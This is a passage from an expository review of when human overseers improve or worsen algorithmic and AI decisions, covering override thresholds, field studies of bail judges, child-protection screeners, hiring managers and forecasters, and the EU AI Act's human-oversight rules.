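When the two losses are equal, the required ratio is 19 for a system that is wrong 5% of the time, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The ratio rises because an overseer of a more accurate system has fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil. An overseer who catches 40% of errors can change about 2.1% of right outputs at the 5% error rate before the overrides do more harm than good, but only 0.4% at the 1% rate.

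The ratio also explains some of the experimental results. When AI advice was right on 75% of trials, participants needed a ratio above 3 to improve on it, but theirs was about 1.4. The students in the flight simulation needed a ratio of about 7 and had about 8, so they did only slightly better than the aid.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses signal detection theory to set out a similar rule for single cases. The best policy is to report an error only when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to appear with a wrong output than with a right one. The threshold is the same (1 − e)/e × M/L, if L and M cover the whole difference between deciding well and badly. With a 1% error rate and equal losses, a warning sign justifies an override only if it is at least 99 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, so a vague feeling that something is off will rarely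 be enough.

Organisations can also send only some cases for review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from documents. If q is the probability that the software read a field correctly, and r is the probability that the field is wrong after review, review pays when

q < 1 − r − c/L

If reviewers leave 2% of fields wrong and a review costs a hundredth as much as an error, only fields with less than a 97% chance of being right are worth reviewing. The cut-off should be higher for a payment amount than for a field where a mistake does little harm. The reviewers' error rate must include errors they introduce.

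With this kind of selection, the overseer in the example can add value. Suppose the system with a 1% error rate marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and these include eight of its ten errors. If the overseer reviews only those 100, they fix about three errors and create about two, whereas reviewing everything created 16 more errors than it fixed. This works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors, because the overseer never sees the errors that weren't marked as doubtful.

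### How a less accurate overseer can still help

The formula has no term for how accurate the overseer would be working alone. An overseer who would do worse than the system on the whole caseload can still improve the system's results by intervening in the right cases.

Private information makes this possible. Suppose an overseer of the 1% system intervenes only after learning a particular kind of fact that the system lacks, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Such facts turn up in 10% of the cases the system gets wrong and 0.05% of those it gets right, so the ratio is 200. In 1,000 cases, the overseer fixes one error and creates about half an error on average. This overseer improves the results despite having a quarter of the catch rate of the first overseer, whose interventions make the results worse.

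Researchers can test whether experts have information that an algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examined 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure. Physicians were right about whether to admit a patient in 55% of cases, while admitting only those who scored above 7 would have been right in 79%.

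Much of that gap reflects the physicians' caution. They admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a serious outcome, while following the cut-off of 7 would have meant admitting only 73% of them. A cut-off of 0 would have matched the physicians' 99% and been right in 53% of cases, about the same as the physicians.

The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 1,000 such pairs, swapping the physicians' two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. If the physicians had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, these numbers should have been roughly equal. The test doesn't show what else they knew, but they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

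The physicians' private information did not guarantee better predictions overall. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) added the physicians' decisions to a statistical prediction for all of the same patients. The average squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest using physicians' judgement selectively, for the groups of patients where it improves predictions most.

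An overseer can also help without private information, by making different mistakes from the system. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows mathematically that a person who is less accurate than the system overall can improve the combined result if they do better on some types of case. The benefit shrinks when the person and the system make similar mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in two sets of forecasts, strongly in one and modestly in the other.

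Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much accuracy could be gained because people and an AI model make different mistakes. They used 3,957 questions, many of them typical of AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, working without AI, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

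The researchers could not find a rule that came close. They tried 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures, and even the best rule in each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that essentially any method of combining forecasts that sometimes beats every forecaster will at other times do worse than all of them. The exception is to defer to a forecaster who is certain and whose stated probabilities are reliable. An organisation therefore has to measure d and f in its own setting.

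Shi and colleagues also tested help from AI, including an arrangement in which a model broke each question into parts and usually suggested answers for people to edit. On questions the model got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% without this help to 21.8% with it. On questions the model got right, people with this help were wrong about half as often, and their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. These comparisons between conditions may not show the effect of the help itself.

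By the same figures, if the people's answer is final, they did better with the help when a missed error and a false override are equally harmful, but worse once a missed error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful, because they caught fewer errors with the help. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the wrong arrangement for a system whose missed errors are dangerous.

### Knowledge that cannot change the decision

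Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that finding private information isn't enough to justify review. What an overseer knows has decision value only if it can change the best action. They measure this with boundary regret, which is the loss from sticking with the system's action after learning what the overseer thinks:

boundary regret = V(b′) − R(a, b′)

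Here a is the best action given the system's estimate alone, and b′ is the estimate after adding the overseer's opinion. R(a, b′) is the expected reward from keeping a, and V(b′) is the expected reward from the best action available. If a is still the best action, the two rewards are equal, so boundary regret is zero.

Suppose a classifier puts the chance of disease at 10% and a radiologist's reading raises it to 30%. Correctly reporting disease earns 5 points, correctly reporting no disease earns 1, and mistakes earn nothing. At 10%, the best report is "no disease", which earns 0.9 points on average, while "disease" earns 0.5. At 30%, "disease" earns 1.5 on average and "no disease" only 0.7, so boundary regret is 0.8. If both correct reports earned 1 point, "no disease" would still be the best report at 30%, so the radiologist's reading would add no value.

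Nobody knows before the reading which way it will move the estimate, so the value of consulting the radiologist is the average boundary regret over all the readings they might give. Shah and colleagues confirmed this with a computer-checked proof. If a quarter of readings would raise the estimate to 30% and the rest would lower it to about 3%, consulting is worth a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2 points. This is an upper limit because it assumes that someone combines the two opinions perfectly and acts on the result.

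Shah and colleagues applied the measure to 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions. For each of the 25 pairs of radiologist and condition, they compared the boundary regret with how much the radiologist improved the classifier's predictions, under three reward schemes. They also looked at the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most.

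| Reward scheme | Report disease above | Correlation between better predictions and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct reports count equally | 50% | 0.48 | 11% |
| Finding disease counts five times as much | 17% | −0.05 | 28% |
| Correctly ruling out disease counts five times as much | 83% | −0.11, in the 7 pairs with any boundary regret | 97% |

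The radiologists, images and classifier were the same throughout. Under the last scheme, the classifier's estimates were rarely close to 83%, so even a radiologist's strong disagreement almost never changed which report was best.

This matters when reviewers are scarce. When rewards were equal and there was time to review a tenth of the images, choosing them by expected boundary regret raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the images on which the radiologist would most improve the prediction raised it by 4.6 points, little better than the 3.9 points from choosing at random. Choosing the images whose estimates were closest to 50% raised it by 7.4 points, so a hospital could get most of the benefit without estimating boundary regret.

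The study is more useful as a demonstration of the principle than as a guide to current systems. Reviewing half of the images raised accuracy by 33 points, so the classifier must have been wrong at least 33% of the time. The researchers also treated the majority view of other radiologists as the truth, so the classifier could never get credit for spotting something that most of them had missed.

### When the overseer and the system share evidence

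Boundary regret assumes that someone combines the two opinions correctly, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view when it wasn't. This mistake is called correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out when the harm from it outweighs the benefit of the AI's advice.

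Two opinions can be worth far more than one if they rest on different evidence. In an example from the paper, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. With one positive opinion, the chance of disease is 6.5%. With two independent positive opinions, it is 83%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw, its agreement adds no information, and a doctor who counts it as a second opinion will treat many healthy people.

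Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, each side's information has a precision, which is higher when its estimates scatter less around the truth. Suppose the person, the AI and what everyone knew beforehand all have a precision of 1. The person and the AI then each have an expected squared error of 0.50 alone. For a person who uses the AI's advice but neglects the overlap, the error is

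1/3 + 2 × overlap/9

With an overlap of 25% the error is 0.39, so the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. At 75% the advantage disappears, and at 90% the error is 0.53, so the advice makes the person less accurate. In general, advice helps even a person who double-counts if the overlap is below one half, but advice from a weak AI does harm when the overlap is higher than that.

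Once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with a person who doesn't allow correctly for the overlap. Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable if people do not learn to use AI better. That conclusion depends on people continuing to make the same mistake, because in the model a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something. The model is purely theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research.

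Showing people the facts of a case instead of a recommendation might limit double-counting. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, studied software that picks out a few important facts, which a person can check and combine with private information. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The decision-makers were simulated and had no private information, so the benefit for real overseers is still a conjecture.

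### Reasons for review that the formulas leave out

All of these calculations measure an overseer's value by the decisions the overseer changes. But some checks are useful because people expect them. A taxpayer who knows that an official might read their return has a reason to be honest, even if the official never finds a mistake.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically. An applicant knows something relevant, such as how likely they are to repay a loan, and wants the most favourable decision. If a fixed rule decides every case, the lender can't be sure that applicants' statements will be informative. If a person with discretion decides some cases, applicants can have a reason to make informative statements, which the automated rule can then use in the rest. The person may add value this way even if they are less accurate than the rule. The result assumes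 that applicants don't all say the same thing, and it hasn't been tested with real applicants.

Accountability is another omission. An official who has to sign a refusal can be asked to explain it, and knowing this may make them more careful. Holding the official accountable is fair only if they had the power to decide otherwise.

People may also have a right to be heard. Someone who loses a benefit can reasonably expect to put their case to a person who can change the decision, even if such hearings don't make decisions more accurate on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* cautions that there are often moral reasons to prefer human decision-makers. A hearing can also improve accuracy, because the claimant may supply information that was missing from the file.

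The formula can still show how many errors honouring such a right would add. With the 1% system and equal losses, reviewing all 1,000 cases adds about 16 errors. Reviewing only the cases where someone objects would probably add fewer, because people who object are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision.

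## What overrides have done in working institutions

It is harder to tell whether an override was a good idea in a courtroom or a hiring office than in a laboratory experiment, where researchers know the right answers. Courts and employers have no such answers to check against, and the override itself often hides the evidence they would need.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 of them and detains the other 20. Of the 80, 16 miss a court date or commit a new offence. The court's records can't show how many of the 20 would have done the same if released. If all of them would have, following the algorithm would have led to 36 cases of misconduct instead of 16. If none would have, the judge jailed 20 people unnecessarily.

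Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, calls this the selective label problem. It can make a study almost worthless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) wanted to know what share of 62 bail judges did worse than an algorithm they could overrule. Without further evidence about the detained defendants, the answer could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Employers have the same difficulty, because they never learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

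An override may also serve a goal that the tool ignores. A judge may depart from a risk score at sentencing because the crime deserves a harsher punishment, and that departure isn't evidence of how well the judge predicts reoffending. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer where the average error grew from 32% to 65% when forecasters raised the software's sales forecasts. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent shops from running out, which is more than the shops would probably sell. Their changes may still have been poor, since they had never worked out how large that margin should be, but comparing the changes with actual sales can't show whether they were.

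### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues chose a setting that reduces both problems. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, the law let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. In each of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

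The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this to estimate what the detained defendants would have done:

1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score, and recorded what share of them each judge released and how many of those released committed misconduct.
2. They extended the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%, to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
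3. They repeated this for other risk scores, then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

If the last step did not match release rates, a lenient judge would look worse than a strict one just for releasing a larger number of risky people.

The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

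The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm, much as Goldberg had modeled clinicians' judgments. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

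The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were no more experienced, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

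The result depends on the extrapolation in the second step, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. The description of the better judges is less reliable because it is based on only about six people, 10% of 62. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those six reliably, so a court couldn't use this method to reserve the power to override for its best judges.

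Judges also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for following or rejecting a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it can expect less blame if the defendant reoffends.

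Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on courts. They give particular weight to the first randomised trial, which covered 1,891 cases. The judge followed the tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, but made no fewer errors with the tool than without it. A further analysis found that the tool was wrong more often than the unaided judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail too readily. But the trial had only one judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges ranged from much worse than the algorithm to better than it, so one judge's results are weak evidence about other judges.

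The review also reports that judges in Virginia relied less on sentencing scores over time, and presents this as reassuring evidence about automation bias. It is only partly reassuring, because judges who ignore a score avoid its mistakes but also lose any useful information it contains.

### Child protection hotlines

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff treat wrong scores. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised a family's records as a score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn it away. For a time the tool received wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries, so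 some of its scores were too high or too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the screeners' decisions. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been well founded.

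Screeners were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 57% of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all families with that label.

The recalculated score is only what the tool would have displayed with correct data, though De-Arteaga and colleagues treat it as the right score. Some records had also changed since the call. If investigations added information that raised a family's score, the tool would seem to have underestimated investigated families, and screeners would get credit for foresight they lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault did.

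"A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" credits the screeners' success partly to the county's decision to leave them full access to the original records, which still had the correct entries. The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could see a score predicting removal to foster care within two years. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these cases. Children whose scores were available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

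The tool relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reached the computers that produced the scores. Workers knew about these limits. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though the law required an investigation. If a child had a long history, the score would be high even when the new report described nothing that legally counted as abuse. Because the score and the allegation overlapped little, workers had less risk of counting the same evidence twice.

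The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them time looking up family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They did not simply send more investigators to families with high scores. The gains were largest in complicated cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

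The trial is strong evidence that the tool helped the workers, but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the tool. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate its performance, and concluded that it would have done worse. The main health result, an index of six components, was also close to the usual limit of statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the components in advance, but not the index.

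The same workers also handled families with and without the score. If they learned from the score what to look for and then noticed it in families without one, the trial would understate the score's benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that designs which switch a tool on and off between cases can give biased results when users adapt to it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials it reviewed dealt with such adaptation.

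Overrides can also change who bears the errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Allegheny County in which screeners' judgement narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the tool alone to 9%. It also cites a Kentucky bail reform in which judges overrode the default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

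### Hiring, stock and sales forecasts

Businesses measure results more often than courts do, and some can try both options at once. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired workers for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could ignore the rating, and the researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired.

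Half the workers in these jobs left within about 99 days, many of them soon after weeks of paid training, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay. Among those who left, green workers stayed 12 days longer than yellow ones, who stayed 18 days longer than red ones. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Where the researchers could measure output, they found no sign that these workers were more productive. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have found better workers.

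The researchers could not see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager hired a yellow one instead, they counted an exception that the manager never chose to make. An unpleasant workplace could therefore have many exceptions and short stays, whatever the manager's judgement. The researchers compared managers who had similar applicant pools, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

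*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a car-parts retailer that avoided the problem with an experiment. The retailer's software recommended removing certain parts from shops, and its merchants could overrule the software. For each part, the company followed the software in some randomly selected shops and the merchants in others, so it could see the results of both choices. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they increased profits for parts whose sales were still growing. Software that learns from past sales probably has little useful data when demand for a part is just starting to rise. The experiment concerned parts that the software recommended dropping, so it doesn't show how merchants would do at dropping parts the software recommended keeping.

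Forecasts are even easier to judge, because a company can compare the software's figure and the adjusted one with the sales that followed. Fildes and Goodwin did this for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, which adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

Large changes usually improved the forecast, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need nerve to make a big change, so they do it only with good reason, such as knowing about a coming promotion. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes to show they were doing their job. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) attribute this to a general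 bias towards optimism. Banning upward changes and keeping the downward ones would have reduced the three companies' error by more than 20 points.

Ordering planners to make bigger changes would probably not help, because the size of a change was only a sign that the planner knew something. Weak software may also explain some of the planners' success. Companies sometimes gave the software only six months of sales data, which left obvious errors for people to correct.

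### College advisers and admissions officers

At Georgia State University, an algorithm flagged students at risk of failing or dropping out, and advisers decided how to respond. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, 520 students had specially trained advisers who used these alerts, and 517 had ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the first group. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined records of 5,269 meetings to find out whether the advisers had used information the algorithm lacked.

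The researchers looked for actions, such as sending a student to a career counsellor, that were related to the student's later results even among students who looked alike in the university's data. If such a relationship exists, the advisers may have known something that wasn't in the data. Five types of action showed this relationship, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on such knowledge. Advisers' notes mention money trouble, family circumstances and career plans.

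Schechtman and colleagues prove that a test of this kind can't establish expertise, because advisers might have recognised which students were struggling without choosing an action that helped them. The researchers had no record of the risk predictions the advisers saw, so they could not tell when an adviser had gone against one. Only Georgia State, of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, had significant gains, and it had just five advisers over the whole period. The study makes it likely that advisers had private information, but it does not measure how much their overrides helped students.

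Lee and colleagues studied a narrower question at a selective US university. They tested whether arbitrary differences between models' scores affect admissions decisions when officers review the applications. They trained two equally accurate models on slightly different past data, and the models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 round, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

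The officers therefore protected applicants from chance. They may have done so by weighing the score against essays and references, or by barely looking at it. A university has no agreed list of who deserved a place, so the experiment can't show whether the officers' independence led to better decisions.

### What useful overrides have in common

| Who could override | Information the tool lacked | What they could learn afterwards | Result |
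|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Home address, mental illness, threats to others | Misconduct only by people they released | Worse on average, better for about one judge in ten |
| Call screeners | The call itself and correct records | Findings only on families they had investigated | Resisted many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Hiring managers | Impressions from interviews | How long their hires stayed, but not how rejected applicants would have done | Shorter stays where exceptions were common |
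| Merchants | Possibly new trends in demand | Sales of the parts they kept | Lower profit overall, higher for growing products |
| Sales forecasters | Promotions and price changes | Actual sales, for every forecast | Small gain, mostly from large and downward changes |

Nearly everyone in the table had private information, so having it does not explain who did well. The Allegheny screeners could look up the correct entry in a record. The weaker bail judges saw an out-of-state address, which was also a fact but a poor predictor. Overrides seem to help when the extra fact bears directly on the outcome and the overseer knows that the tool has missed it.

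Feedback matters less than Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise might suggest. The forecasters saw the true result every time and still made the same optimistic mistakes. None of the companies kept a good record of why people had changed a forecast, so a planner who had been wrong about a promotion could not easily look back and learn from it.

Incentives can lead people to override a system for reasons other than correcting its mistakes. Sales colleagues' enthusiasm encouraged forecasters to raise their figures, and the recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study probably did not manage the people they hired. A small deterrent may make overseers more selective, as the fear of a conspicuous mistake seems to have done for large forecast changes. But in Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval only to turn families away, which may partly explain why they were worse at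 resisting scores that were too high.

Counting overrides is a poor way to find bad overseers. The stronger and weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a limit on overrides would have restricted both groups equally. These comparisons are tentative because the studies differ in many ways and none randomized feedback or incentives.

### From risk scores to language models and agents

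All of these institutions used older prediction tools. Even the papers from 2025 and 2026 describe decisions made between 2016 and 2022. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in courts still rely on traditional statistics. Each tool turned a fixed list of facts into a score or forecast, so a user could find out what it left out.

A language model that reads the whole case file would have the allegation, the interview notes and the court officer's remarks, which only the overseer had in these studies. The overseer would then have an advantage only in what nobody wrote down, such as how a child behaved during a visit, and could less easily tell what the model had overlooked. Bail judges' overrides already did harm on average, so there is reason to doubt that people would improve on a more capable system by general judgement alone.

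The Allegheny result may apply better to language models. A model can misread a document or state a fact that is not in it, and an overseer who has the document can check, as the screeners checked the records. Checking takes time, which a screener with one family's file has but a person supervising a fast-moving agent may not.

People who supervise agents also face the selective label problem. When a developer blocks a command, nobody learns whether it would have done damage, so a log of blocked commands can't show how many blocks were mistakes. Unlike courts, software companies can run a blocked command in an isolated copy of the system and see what happens. They could also do what the car-parts retailer did and choose at random, in low-risk cases, whether to follow the person or the agent. Wang and Baiocchi's work suggests running such a test long enough for approval fatigue to show.

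## How law and design can keep a human check while planning for error

Lawmakers can accept that human overseers make mistakes and still keep them. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and still requires that a person be able to overrule the machine.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and criminal justice. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, decide not to use the system, and halt it safely with a stop button or something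 similar.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to develop their skills. The Parliament concluded that high-risk systems needed safer designs and meaningful oversight by trained people. Legislators who described overseers as fallible thus asked for a stronger human check.

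The Act focuses less on people who overrule a system when it is right. In 2023 the Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risks or harm performance, according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023). The final text left this out. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy even if this leads to occasional mistakes. Those mistakes can be serious, as they were for most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm.

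The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses, if the requirement would be disproportionate.

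Suppose each of two reviewers rejects 40% of false matches and 2% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block 64% of the false matches and about 4% of the correct ones. The gain will usually be smaller, because both reviewers see the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name. They may also rely on each other. Gaube and colleagues found a risk in a hiring example that responsibility would become unclear between two overseers. In the flight simulations, working in pairs made no significant difference to how many of the aid's mistakes students caught.

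### When the duties apply

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

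The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) reports that the delay left the human oversight duties unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real.

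EU data protection law already generally prohibits computers from making decisions alone when those decisions seriously affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. On this reading, a lender could not avoid the prohibition by adding a reviewer who almost always follows the score.

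### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the Act for giving the duty concerning automation bias to the provider, which they consider the wrong company or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles, how long each may take, what training the overseer gets and what happens to someone who disagrees with the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with the article that sets out the provider's duty, so that deployers share that duty.

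Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. They argue that a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A warning would probably achieve little, since telling students in the flight experiments to check the aid made no significant difference.

A regulator would struggle to prove a breach. One wrong decision does not show automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. People also sometimes disagree about the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a provider promises that its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may reasonably consider that process fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the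 rates equal.

The Act also has a gap before any of these duties apply. Providers can classify some systems in the listed areas as not high-risk, for example because the system is not meant to influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". This exemption relies on the review working, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that it will.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to require companies to follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be best, but they expect little political support for the cost.

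### Checking the system before anyone uses it

Green makes a more basic objection to oversight rules, that they make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green therefore proposes two steps before a government agency may use an algorithm. First, the agency must justify in writing using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and give evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public and an accountable body then review the case, and the agency may go ahead only with approval.

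This moves part of the human check earlier. A benefits officer with a queue of claims can correct one decision at a time, while the people who review a proposal can refuse the whole system and have longer to think about it. Under Green's procedure, evidence of human error also weakens the agency's case for using the algorithm, whereas an error-focused portrayal would count it only against the staff. If staff catch few mistakes, the agency can no longer cite their review as a safeguard, so it has to show that the algorithm is acceptable without that review or do without the algorithm.

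But approval in advance can't replace the officer. The fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool appeared after call screeners had started using it, and they resisted many of its wrong scores. Green's procedure could also lead an agency to drop the human check altogether if reviewers concluded that the algorithm was accurate enough on its own.

Gaube and colleagues include both kinds of check in a three-layer framework. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. Other staff watch for a decline in the tool's accuracy across many patients and can have the tool retrained. A compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal duties. Staff in each layer can alert the others. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had no second layer, so each had to detect the classifier's decline alone.

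The framework includes a template in which an organisation records who monitors what, which signals they see and when they may intervene. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This revealed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

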